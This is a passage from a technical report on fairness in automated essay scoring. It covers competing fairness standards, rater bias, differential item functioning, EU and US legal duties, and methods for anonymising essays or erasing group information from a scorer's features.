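| 2 | 20 | 30 | 2 for 80%, 3 for 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 3 for 80%, 2 for 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | always 4 |

This scorer meets the second standard exactly, because it treats essays of the same quality identically. It produces these results:

| Result | Group A | Group B |
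|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.98 | 2.02 |
| Essays with a wrong score | 10% | 10% |
| Deserving essays that fail | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Undeserving essays that pass | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |
| Average true quality of essays scored 3 | 2.86 | 2.73 |

The two groups' average scores differ by 0.96 points. Closing that gap would mean giving group B's essays almost a point more than equally good essays from group A.

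Equalizing the error rates would also conflict with equal treatment, although less obviously. Deserving students in group B fail more often only because more of them are near the pass mark. To bring their failure rate down to group A's 8.6%, the scorer would have to fail about 13% of group B's essays of quality 3 while still failing 20% of group A's. The overall error rate is the same for both groups, so a tester who reported only that rate would find no difference between them.

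The last row concerns a fourth standard, sufficiency, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. Here a 3 means slightly less in group B. To fix that, the scorer would have to mark group B's students more harshly *because* they belong to group B. This is a poor way to mark an exam, though it might suit someone who only wants the best prediction of a student's skill.

If the groups' essays really differ in quality, a perfect scorer would meet every standard except equal averages. Better accuracy therefore reduces the conflicts among the other standards, but it won't equalise the averages. An examiner can often reduce those conflicts without using group membership, for example by having a person rate every essay that the scorer gives a 2 or a 3.

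For marking essays, giving equal scores for equal quality seems the best of these standards. Differences between groups' average scores are still a good reason to look for a fault in the test or in earlier teaching. Even a score that accurately reflects the effects of poor schooling may be an unfair reason for a university to reject a student.

### When the human raters are wrong

The example assumed that true quality was known. In practice, testers use human ratings, and raters can share a prejudice. In Johnson and VanBrackle's Georgia study, raters were harsher on features of African American English than on English learners' errors.

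Suppose raters deduct 0.3 points for dialect features on a test where dialect is irrelevant. A scorer that copies this deduction will show no conditional score gap, so it would pass the usual thresholds despite being unfair. A scorer that ignores dialect is fair, but the thresholds would flag it because it will appear to favour writers who use those features by 0.3 points and its scores will agree less with the raters'.

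But a scorer that departs from human ratings isn't always correcting them. It might give a group higher scores because it misses weak evidence that the raters noticed. Alghamdi and Alghizzi pooled three studies of second-language assessment and found a correlation of only .66 between models and human raters, and rater bias probably doesn't explain most of that disagreement.

Statistical models of raters help only up to a point. Debelak and Ziegler describe the multi-facet Rasch model, which can treat people and programs as raters of the same essays who differ in strictness. In a common form,

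log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = quality of the essay − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

A tester can add a term to the statistical model for each combination of rater and group, to show whether one rater is harsher than the others on a group. But if all the raters are equally harsh on a dialect, the model estimates a lower quality for those essays. If only the scoring program isn't harsh, the model shows that it differs from the human raters, but not which of them is right.

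Better evidence has to come from outside those ratings. Researchers can run the paired-essay test described earlier on new human raters, changing only the dialect features. If the versions without those features get higher scores, the raters are responding to dialect, and a scorer that doesn't respond to it should give different scores. Researchers can also check whether the scores predict something later, such as course grades, equally well in each group. This tests for predictive bias, though the teachers who gave the grades may share the raters' prejudice.

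Alghamdi and Alghizzi describe agreement with human raters as necessary but not sufficient for validity. "Necessary" is too strong when there is good evidence that the raters are biased, because a fair scorer would have to disagree with them about the affected essays. Without such evidence, low agreement is still a warning that the scores may not be valid.

### Differential item functioning

Test developers have a standard method for finding unfair questions. A question, or item, shows differential item functioning (DIF) if students with the same overall skill do better or worse on it depending on their group. For a question marked right or wrong, a common version fits

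log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × skill + c × group

where skill is usually the student's score on the rest of the test. If c is clearly different from zero, the question favours one group, and a panel then decides whether the reason is part of the construct.

With essays, each writing task would be an item. DIF analysis could show, for instance, that students from poor families do worse on a question about summer projects than their other writing predicts. If a task shows DIF in the machine's scores but not in the human ones, the automated scorer is the likely source. If both sets of scores show DIF, the source is probably the task or something the automated scorer and the human raters share.

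The method needs several answers from each student, or an essay plus results from another test. The public corpora don't link essays to other answers by the same writers, so testers have nothing independent to match on. Matching students on five of ELLIPSE's six trait scores and examining the sixth would not solve this, because the same raters gave all six after reading the same essay, and a poor impression of the grammar can lower every score. Testing agencies hold better data. For example, the study of ELPA21 speaking scores described earlier could match students on listening, reading and writing.

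DIF analysis also misses bias that disadvantages a group by the same amount on every task or in every score, because the measure of that group's skill is then too low as well and no single item stands out.

### What professional standards ask for

The main professional code in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly. The current edition, from 2014, defines fairness in a passage that Debelak and Ziegler quote: scores should have the same meaning for everyone in the intended population, and characteristics irrelevant to the construct should not help or harm anyone. This definition is closer to equal scores for equal quality than to equal group averages, although "the same meaning" could also describe sufficiency.

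The *Standards* set no maximum score gap, but developers following them should document the basis for an automated scoring method and collect evidence that scores on written answers are valid for relevant subgroups. The 2022 *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment*, from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, also cover automated scoring. None of these documents is law. Debelak and Ziegler add that testers should look at groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as girls who speak Spanish, because a scorer can be fair on average to girls and to Spanish speakers but still be unfair to that smaller group.

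### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. The Act's *Recital 56* explains that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and that bad ones can repeat old patterns of discrimination. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that develop them have extra duties.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of which systems count as high-risk. A system that proposes grades for assignments counting towards a final evaluation is high-risk. A language app that students choose to use for corrections, with no certificate at the end, is not high-risk. A tool that only looks for odd patterns in grades teachers have already given can be exempt.

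An automated scorer remains in the high-risk category even when a teacher approves each grade, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments on that draft until 23 July 2026, so the final wording may differ. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and a general chatbot may not be intended for grading. A school that uses one to grade might take on a provider's duties itself, because Article 25 of the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider.

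Most of the duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates for essay scorers are now:

| Scorer | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | from the start |
| Already on the market before then | only after a significant change in its design |
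| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Replacing the language model inside a scorer would probably count as a significant change, though the regulation doesn't mention that case.

The duties include much of the work described in these sections. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. For an essay scorer, that should mean explaining why the human scores are an acceptable standard. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess such a scorer's effect on fundamental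 rights before using it.

Measuring gaps between groups requires data about groups, which European privacy law restricts. A new Article 4a, already in force, lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require showing the data to the scorer, and a tester should keep them in a separate file.

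### Civil rights law in the United States

No federal civil rights statute sets a permitted score gap for automated scoring. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all public schools. Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act cover disability. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers that keep students from participating equally. A science scorer that deducts marks for English learners' grammar would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

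A scorer that deliberately treats students differently by race would be the clearest legal violation. Adding points to one racial group's scores to equalise the averages would carry the same legal risk, and Congress banned that practice for employment tests in 1991.

A scorer that unintentionally harms a group may be a case of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral rule that has unequal effects without adequate justification. Unequal results alone were not enough in 2000, when a federal court upheld Texas's high school graduation test because it found the test educationally justified, even though minority students failed it more often. By that reasoning, construct relevance also matters legally, because a school would struggle to justify a gap that comes from something the test isn't supposed to measure.

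Federal enforcement of this rule has weakened. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to government agencies. In April 2025, an executive order directed those agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the rule from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, so a school should check their current text, along with state law, which can be stricter.

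## Removing identity cues before the essay is scored

An examiner who decides that a feature is irrelevant to a test can try to hide it from the scorer. There are four ways to do this, listed from least to most costly: withhold the student's name and records, redact what the student discloses in the essay, instruct the model to ignore the writer's background, or have another model rewrite the essay in neutral prose. Only rewriting does much to hide style, but many rubrics include style in the score.

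### Withholding names and records

A school can send each essay under a random code and keep names and profile data in a separate file. This removes the most direct identity cues and takes almost no effort. It does not remove cues in the subject matter or style, or correct any bias in the human scores used to train the scorer.

Sending student records with the essays can distort scores in either direction. When Ch'ng and Chua added the records, their scorer's average rose for every group, including by 0.20 points for students with a disability, 0.17 for English learners, and 0.13 for students without either label. The scorer had already rated the first two groups more generously than human raters did, so the records moved its scores for them further from the human scores.

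A name alone may matter less. Ch'ng and Chua mention an earlier test in which swapping names from different ethnic groups within essays had no apparent effect on a scorer built on BERT. This is weak evidence that a general chatbot would be unaffected, because its training data includes those names in many other contexts.

### Redacting what the student discloses

Redaction removes identifying details, such as the names of relatives, schools and towns, from the essay itself. Developers can test redaction software on *The Cleaned Repository of Annotated Personally Identifiable Information*, a collection of over 20,000 student essays with the personal details marked. The collection replaces each detail with a surrogate of the same type, for example one name with another.

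Surrogates keep an essay readable, but they can introduce false clues, like the added signatures that misled a model about writers' first languages. A plain tag such as "NAME" avoids this problem.

Software that masks names and places misses most indirect clues. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of hiding personal attributes in invented online comments. GPT-4o guessed 71% of the attributes correctly from the original comments. Accuracy was still 56% after a Microsoft tool masked the comments, but that figure comes from an earlier study that used GPT-4 to guess.

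A person could remove the indirect clues too, but in a persuasive essay they often support the argument. If a student argues for mixed sports teams by describing her season as the only girl on the wrestling team, deleting the sentence removes one of her examples, and making it vaguer may reduce the credit she gets for it. Even thorough redaction leaves the choice of topic and the writer's style unchanged.

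### What anonymisation left in German résumés

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested which identity cues remain after more careful anonymization. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish. Five language models then wrote a résumé for every pair, 1,200 per model. For each profile, the models received the same qualifications with only the name changed.

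The researchers then deleted the personal details and every mention of the name. They neutralised gendered nouns, changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater" and merging "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) into a single form. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the group from word frequencies and tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen. Random guessing would be right half the time.

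| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |

Gender remained detectable mainly through the choice between near-synonyms. "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, was more typical of résumés written for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use the gendered equivalent and Gemini used "Profi". Part of this leak comes from the neutralising step, which merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into one form but left "Fachkraft" separate, so the text still showed whether the model had chosen a gendered or a neutral word. Merging all three would have hidden that cue, but not Gemini's use of "Profi".

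The ethnicity results offer limited reassurance because the classifier considered only single words. The researchers also chose the simplest version that performed about as well as the best, and it often used just one or two words to predict ethnicity. A language model reading the whole résumé might find more clues.

The gender figures do not apply to essays that students write themselves. A model that had been given a name put the gender cues into the résumés. On PERSUADE essays, Kwako and Ormerod's classifiers predicted gender with a median kappa of only .26, while 87.7% accuracy on two groups of equal size corresponds to a kappa of .75. German also has more pairs of gendered and neutral nouns than English.

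Two lessons do carry over. A classifier may still be able to identify a student's group after every explicit marker has been removed, so a tester has to train a new one on the cleaned text to find out. A model that edits essays before scoring should not receive the student's name, because it might write the student's gender back into the text.

### Telling the scorer to ignore the writer's background

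Instructing the model to ignore identity cues takes almost no effort, but the cues stay in the essay, so the instruction can only change how the model uses them.

Instructing a model to ignore non-native phrasing may not change its scores enough. Jadhav and colleagues tested two models, and both marked down such phrasing despite the instruction. The researchers conclude that instructions are not a sufficient remedy. That conclusion is fair, but every run included the instruction, so their results can't show whether it reduced the penalty. Siedahmed and colleagues compared different instructions and found that a request to accept African American English helped the dialect versions barely more than the standard ones.

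A tester can measure the effect by scoring an original essay and an edited version with and without the instruction:

reduction in penalty = (original − edited, without the instruction) − (original − edited, with it)

Suppose that without the instruction, the original averages 4.2 and the edited version 3.6, and that with it, they average 4.3 and 4.0. The penalty has halved, from 0.6 to 0.3 points. Looking only at the edited version would overstate the improvement as 0.4, because 0.1 of that is a general rise in scores.

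The instruction also has to target what lowers the score. Telling a model to ignore the writer's first language has no effect if it deducts points for missing articles regardless of who wrote the essay. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that models rated learners' Japanese below native writing, with the largest gap in fluency, and predicts that the penalty will persist when identity cues are removed. Telling the model to disregard grammar would address the penalty more directly, but this only suits a test that doesn't measure grammar.

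Naming a group can backfire, as it did when models judged tweets in two dialects. Naming the irrelevant feature, such as article errors, is probably safer than naming the people who tend to produce it.

### Disguising style

Research on hiding a writer's style grew out of the needs of people such as whistleblowers. In a 2012 experiment by Brennan and colleagues, a program identified writers with accuracy at about chance or below when they deliberately changed their style or imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) repeated the test with new writers and added a control group. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing, then described their neighbourhood in about 500 words.

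Choosing among ten candidates, the program identified the right author for 37% of the ordinary essays, 22% of the imitations and 14% of the essays whose writers had simply tried to write differently. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Disguise therefore lowers accuracy, but by less than the original experiment suggested. Brennan and colleagues compared the disguised essays with the writers' earlier samples, which often shared topics with one another, so part of the drop came from the change of topic.

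Wang and colleagues also translated the ordinary essays into German, Japanese or both and back into English. Attribution accuracy fell from 37% to between 24% and 29%, depending on the languages used. These figures are imprecise because the control group had only 21 writers. The attribution programs were also much weaker than the models that can now name authors from a single text.

Asking students to disguise their style makes no sense in an exam meant to measure their best writing. Translation requires nothing from the student, but the version tested handled mistakes badly. The misspelling "optomistic" came back from German unchanged, and "footbal" came back as "foot bales". A current language model would probably fix both, which would remove evidence of the student's spelling.

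Hiding who wrote an essay is also a different task from hiding which group the writer belongs to. The best evidence on groups is the editing experiment by Uluslu and colleagues, in which paraphrasing hid the writer's first language far better than correcting mistakes did.

### Anonymising with a language model

Some newer tools target the clues directly. In TRACE, a method from Yan and colleagues, one model guesses an attribute of the writer and explains its reasoning step by step. A small open model picks out the words it attends to most when answering the same question. An editing model then changes the passages that revealed the attribute, and the cycle repeats.

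This works much better than masking names. GPT-4o's accuracy on the invented comments fell from 71% to 27% or 28%, depending on which model did the editing. On a second set of invented profiles, with GPT-4o as the editor, it fell from 71% to 34%. The gains varied greatly by attribute, as these results for a smaller guessing model, Llama 2 13B, show:

| Attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TRACE |
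|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Accuracy for gender was 53%, which may be little better than guessing between two options. The failure is clearer for income, where accuracy fell by only ten points.

A language model judged how well the edited comments kept their meaning, stayed readable and avoided invented content. TRACE scored 81% or 87% on this measure, again depending on the editing model. The measure suits online comments better than essays, because an edit that makes a student's paragraph easier to read also alters the evidence of the skill that the examiner wants to measure.

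Yan and colleagues also found strings of text that make open models refuse to guess when added to a comment. Accuracy fell below 7%, although the comment was otherwise unchanged. These strings would not help with scoring, because they block the answer to a direct question but leave every clue available to a model that is asked for a score.

A tool that removes identity cues creates a new privacy problem if it sends essays to an outside company. *GRASP* (2026) describes training a small model to edit a text and check the result. A school could in principle run a model that small on its own computers.

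### Neutral rewriting of student essays

The closest test of rewriting in essay scoring is *Content vs. Form*, which examines how much of the score gap between better-off and poorer students comes from the way they write. GPT-4o rewrote about 20,000 PERSUADE essays in its default style, then compared each rewrite with the original. The researchers discarded the 1.6% that it flagged for changed content. A statistical model trained on human scores scored both versions of the remaining essays.

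Rewriting raised average scores in both groups, slightly more for poorer students. With the same scoring model throughout, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.63 to 0.52 points. On the distance learning task, which had the most English learners, it shrank from 0.55 to 0.33.

The researchers attribute most of what remained to content, meaning the students' reasons and evidence. That is plausible but not certain. Their scoring model also used student characteristics as inputs, which rewriting an essay can't change. The model was trained only on students' prose, so its scores for GPT-4o's prose may be unreliable. GPT-4o also checked its own rewrites.

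No people rescored the rewritten essays, and nobody tried to predict the writers' groups from them. A classifier using BERT's summary of each original essay could pick out the better-off student in about 70% of random pairs of one better-off and one poorer student. If some of that signal comes from the choice of arguments, even a perfect change of style would not remove that part. Uluslu and colleagues reran their prediction after editing the essays but did not score them. No published study appears to have edited essays, rerun the prediction and had people rescore them.

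#### Repairing what the rubric scores

The neutral rewrites also have a drawback, because they can improve the writing being scored. One student wrote that "they should decide for themselves stuff relating to the project". GPT-4o turned this into the last of three parallel reasons, saying that student-designed projects would "allow them to make decisions about the project themselves". The rewrite keeps the idea but improves the grammar, vocabulary and organisation, all of which may be in the rubric.

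Having GPT-4o rewrite essays before scoring would do little harm on a science test, but on a writing test the score would partly reflect GPT-4o's writing. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same essays at six levels of style, from very weak to excellent, scores for the lowest and highest levels differed by well over a point on the six-point scale.

An examiner could limit the damage by scoring language from the original essay and reasoning from the rewrite. Identity cues in the writing style could still affect the language score, but the reasoning score would be better protected. Organisation doesn't fit well under either score, because putting reasons in a clear order involves both reasoning and expression.

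Sometimes a lighter edit may be enough. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers, with correct grammar in both. The style had only a small effect on the scores that models gave as peer reviewers, and the effect varied by model. If the same holds for essays, much of the penalty for non-native writing comes from errors rather than style. Correcting the errors could then remove most of the penalty on a test where grammar is irrelevant, even though the writer's first language could usually still be identified.

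### Checking a rewriting step on a sample

Before rewriting every essay, an examiner should find out whether the rewrites hide the group and whether they preserve the skill being scored. Suppose the sample contains 100 essays by English learners and 100 by their classmates. A model rewrites them all without seeing any names. In a new session for each text, GPT-4o then guesses whether the writer is a native speaker, as it did for Yang and colleagues. Human raters score both versions on a six-point scale without knowing that some are rewrites, and no rater sees the same essay twice. The invented results are:

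| Measure | Learners, original | Learners, rewritten | Others, original | Others, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed "non-native" | 70% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Human score for grammar | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Human score for reasoning | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The difference between the groups in "non-native" guesses has dropped from 50 percentage points to 15. If the scorer took half a point off every essay it classified as a learner's, the resulting score gap would shrink from 0.25 points to about 0.08. But GPT-4o may just be bad at guessing from polished prose, so the examiner should also train a new classifier on the rewrites, as Leininger and colleagues did with their résumés, and test it on essays left out of training. With only 200 essays, the classifier could miss a weak signal.

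Having a model rewrite essays before they are scored is unsuitable for a language test, because the raters then mostly score the model's grammar. This is why the gap in grammar scores between the groups fell from 0.8 points to 0.1 after rewriting.

The reasoning scores, which rose by 0.3 points for learners and 0.1 for the others, are harder to interpret. The rewriting model may have strengthened weak arguments, or the raters may have undervalued good arguments in poor English. To tell which, someone who isn't scoring the essays can list the reasons and evidence in each version. If the lists match, the language probably influenced the raters, and the higher scores may be fairer. If the rewrites contain new links between claims or sharper examples, the model has added to the student's argument.

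Automatic similarity measures can't replace that comparison because they can miss changes to a claim, such as "this will help" becoming "this might help" in a persuasive essay. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also produced less confident versions of their papers. Hedging expressions rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, yet the average similarity to the original was .998 out of 1. A separate measure of factual consistency did fall, to .895.

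The sample must also be large enough. If the change in an essay's reasoning score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average change for 100 learners has a standard error of 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain is 0.14 to 0.46 points. The interval for the 0.2-point difference between the two groups' gains is −0.02 to 0.42. Because that interval includes zero, the examiner couldn't yet be sure that rewriting helps learners more.

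Averages can also hide a loss of information about individual students. If two raters' reasoning scores for the original essays correlate at .75, one rater's scores for the originals should correlate about as well with another's scores for the rewrites. A correlation of .50 would mean that rewriting had changed the students' ranking, even if both groups' averages stayed the same.

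## Changing the scorer so that it does not depend on group information

A developer who trains a scorer can change the scorer instead of the essays it scores. The developer can adjust the training essays, the training process, the features the scorer computes, or the finished scores. Researchers developed most of these methods on tweets, biographies and images, and have tried only a few on essay scorers.

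### Rebalancing the training essays

English learners write a small share of the answers in most training sets, so a scorer is trained on few of their answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing that share affects scoring. They used written answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained BERT four times: on answers from English learners only, from other students only, from both groups in the natural mix (about 15% learners), and from both groups in equal shares. The four training sets for a question were the same size, and all four scorers scored the same naturally mixed test answers.

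The table shows medians across questions. The gap, in points, is other students' average score minus learners' average. The column headings give the number of learners who answered each question.

| Training answers | Gap, about 30,000 learners | Gap, about 1,000 learners | Gap, about 200 learners | Accuracy, about 200 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters' own gap | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | – |
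| Natural mix | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 76% |
| Equal shares | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 76% |
| Other students only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 74% |
| Learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 54% |

With large training sets, the mix of groups in the training data hardly mattered. With about 200 learners, training on equal shares of each group made the score gap between groups clearly smaller than the gap in human scores. The published p-value implies that this happened on nine of the ten questions. Guo and colleagues consider this a distortion because they use the human gap as the standard, and they conclude that a small training set should keep the natural mix.

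A smaller gap could also mean that the scorer corrected a bias in the human scores, but the gap alone can't show this, because a scorer that gives every student the same score has no gap either. The learners-only scorer had the smallest gap and by far the worst accuracy, and its gap was zero on at least one question.

The finding for about 1,000 learners is based on only five questions. With so few, the significance test Guo and colleagues used can't give a p-value below .0625, so it could not have detected even a large distortion. The medians are better evidence, and they differ from the human gap by at most 0.05 points.

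### Adding synthetic essays

When a group has written few essays, a developer can ask a language model to write more. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried this at ETS in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five PERSUADE essays at a time, all with the same score and by students of the same race or ethnicity. The models had to infer the group, then write new essays in the same style that would earn the same score. The researchers separated the new essays by whether the model had guessed the group correctly. They added those based on non-White students' writing to 10,875 real essays and trained a small scorer on each combined set.

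The guesses had little to do with the essays. GPT-4 favoured "Asian" and GPT-4o favoured "White", whichever group had written the examples.

Without synthetic essays, the scorer's average was 0.15 standard deviations above the human raters'. With them, the difference was between −0.01 and 0.06, depending on the set, while QWK stayed between .825 and .833. Badola and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, but the synthetic essays reduced overscoring across all groups without bringing the groups closer together. The excess also shrank for White students, whose style the added essays were not meant to copy, and the gap between the most and least generously scored groups was 0.03 standard deviations before the change and 0.03 to 0.07 after it.

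Essays based on a wrong guess helped about as much as essays based on a right one, which also suggests that the benefit did not come from imitating a group's style. The comparison is uneven, though, because the wrong-guess sets contained more than twice as many new essays. Nobody checked whether the new essays deserved the scores they were written to earn. The researchers also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each scorer and to report its performance, which tends to inflate the results for all of them.

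### Adversarial training

Changing the mix of essays doesn't stop a scorer from using group information that helps it predict the human scores. Adversarial training is a more direct attempt. The developer trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the writer's group from the scorer's features. Meanwhile, training adjusts the layers that compute those features to make this quantity as small as possible:

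scoring error − λ × adversary's error

Subtracting the adversary's loss rewards features that make it hard for the adversary to predict the writer's group, and λ sets how much this counts relative to accurate scoring. The adversary continues to train throughout, so the features have to keep changing to prevent it from predicting the group well.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure to detect a demographic attribute is poor evidence that the attribute has been removed. They trained a small network to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding whether its author was Black or White. The race labels were guesses based on the author's location and choice of words. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the adversary ended at 49.0%. The researchers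 then froze the network's features and trained a new classifier of the same design to predict race from them. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a new classifier had reached 64.5%, so the method removed only some of the information about race.

The likely reason is that the features are trained only against the adversary's current state at each step, while a new classifier can be trained on the finished features for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and higher values of λ. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the group information, and with λ above 5 the network stopped learning its main task.

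Later work got closer to chance, but only for the features it targeted. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital notes while hiding the patient's recorded race. With five equally common labels, chance accuracy is 20%. New linear and nonlinear classifiers reached only about 20.5% using the model's features at the last piece of the input. But a linear classifier still reached about 32% using the average of the features over the whole input, which the training had not targeted. Another 800 training steps raised the first figure to about 23%. A developer of an essay scorer should therefore test the features used to produce the score, in the version of the model that will be used.

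### Erasing a direction from the features

Erasure leaves the training process alone and edits the finished features. It suits a scorer like XLNet, whose last layer is a weighted sum. Let h be an essay's features, measured from the average over all essays, and let u be a direction of length 1 along which the groups differ. Linear erasure subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

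Here h · u means multiplying each feature by the matching entry of u and adding up the results.

Take an invented scorer with two features, used on equal numbers of English learners and other students. The other students' essays average (3, 4) and the learners' average (−3, −4). The difference between these averages is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). One learner's essay has the features (2, −4). Its component along u is

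2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2

Subtracting −2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the features gives (3.2, −2.4). The same operation moves both groups' averages to (0, 0).

Suppose the score is 3.5 + 0.1h₁ + 0.05h₂. Before erasure, the learners average 3.0 and the other students average 4.0. Afterwards, both groups average 3.5, and the score of the essay with features (2, −4) rises from 3.5 to 3.7.

The developer could get the same scores by keeping the original features and changing the weights from 0.1 and 0.05 to 0.04 and −0.03. Kwako and Ormerod suggest doing this to an essay scorer, using the direction that a probe relies on. They did not test the idea, and they warn that it might reduce accuracy. In this example, the second feature now lowers the score instead of raising it, so if it measured the strength of a student's evidence, the scorer would take off points for good evidence. A real scorer has hundreds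 of features, so removing one direction usually does less damage.

#### Removing one direction after another

After a developer removes the direction that one classifier uses to predict the group, a new classifier can often find another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the removal in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier, remove its direction, and train a new one on what remains, until no linear classifier predicts the group better than the base rate.

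They tested this on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still classify 85.0% of the words correctly.

The method also lowers accuracy. In a second test, a classifier used BERT's features to identify people's professions from short biographies. Using 300 linear classifiers to remove gender information from those features reduced a measure of the gap in how well the profession classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.184 to 0.095. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

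Repeated rounds of removal may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the groups' averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed other information less.

#### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the averages are what matters for linear classifiers. If every group has the same average features, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. For two groups whose averages differ by d, it amounts to

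h′ = h − d × (dᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If all the features vary equally and independently, this is the same as the simpler formula above. Otherwise, taking the correlations into account does less damage to the remaining information.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the profession classifier's inequality between equally qualified men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited features, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the inequality went back up to 0.158, even though the edit hid gender from linear classifiers.

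#### Why nonlinear classifiers can still find the group

Two groups can have identical averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that the features (h₁, h₂) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for learners' essays and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for other students' essays, with both options equally common in each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But h₁ × h₂ is 1 for every learner and −1 for everyone else, and a neural network can learn to compute that product, although a linear classifier can't.

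A last layer that only takes a weighted sum can't turn this pattern into a difference between average scores, but the pattern can still affect results once cut points are applied. For example, if the score is 3.5 + 0.25h₁ + 0.25h₂, half the learners get 4.0 and half get 3.0, while all the other students get 3.5. With a pass mark of 3.75, half the learners pass and all the other students fail.

Erasing information from an early layer is riskier, because the later layers are nonlinear and might recover it. Belrose and colleagues developed a version that erases at every layer, but tested it on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, rather than on demographic groups. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network instead of a linear classifier to identify the information to remove. This can catch more patterns, but a different network may still detect patterns it missed. Belrose and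 colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the features, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

### Erasing only the differences between equally good essays

Even perfect linear erasure has a drawback for scoring because it gives every group the same average score. If the other students' essays in the example really were a point better on average, learners would get higher scores than those students for equally good work.

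*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a general form of this conflict for tasks with two outcomes. Suppose the group is associated with the outcome, and a linear model can still predict the outcome from the edited features. If the features no longer reveal the group linearly over the whole population, they must reveal it among cases with the same outcome.

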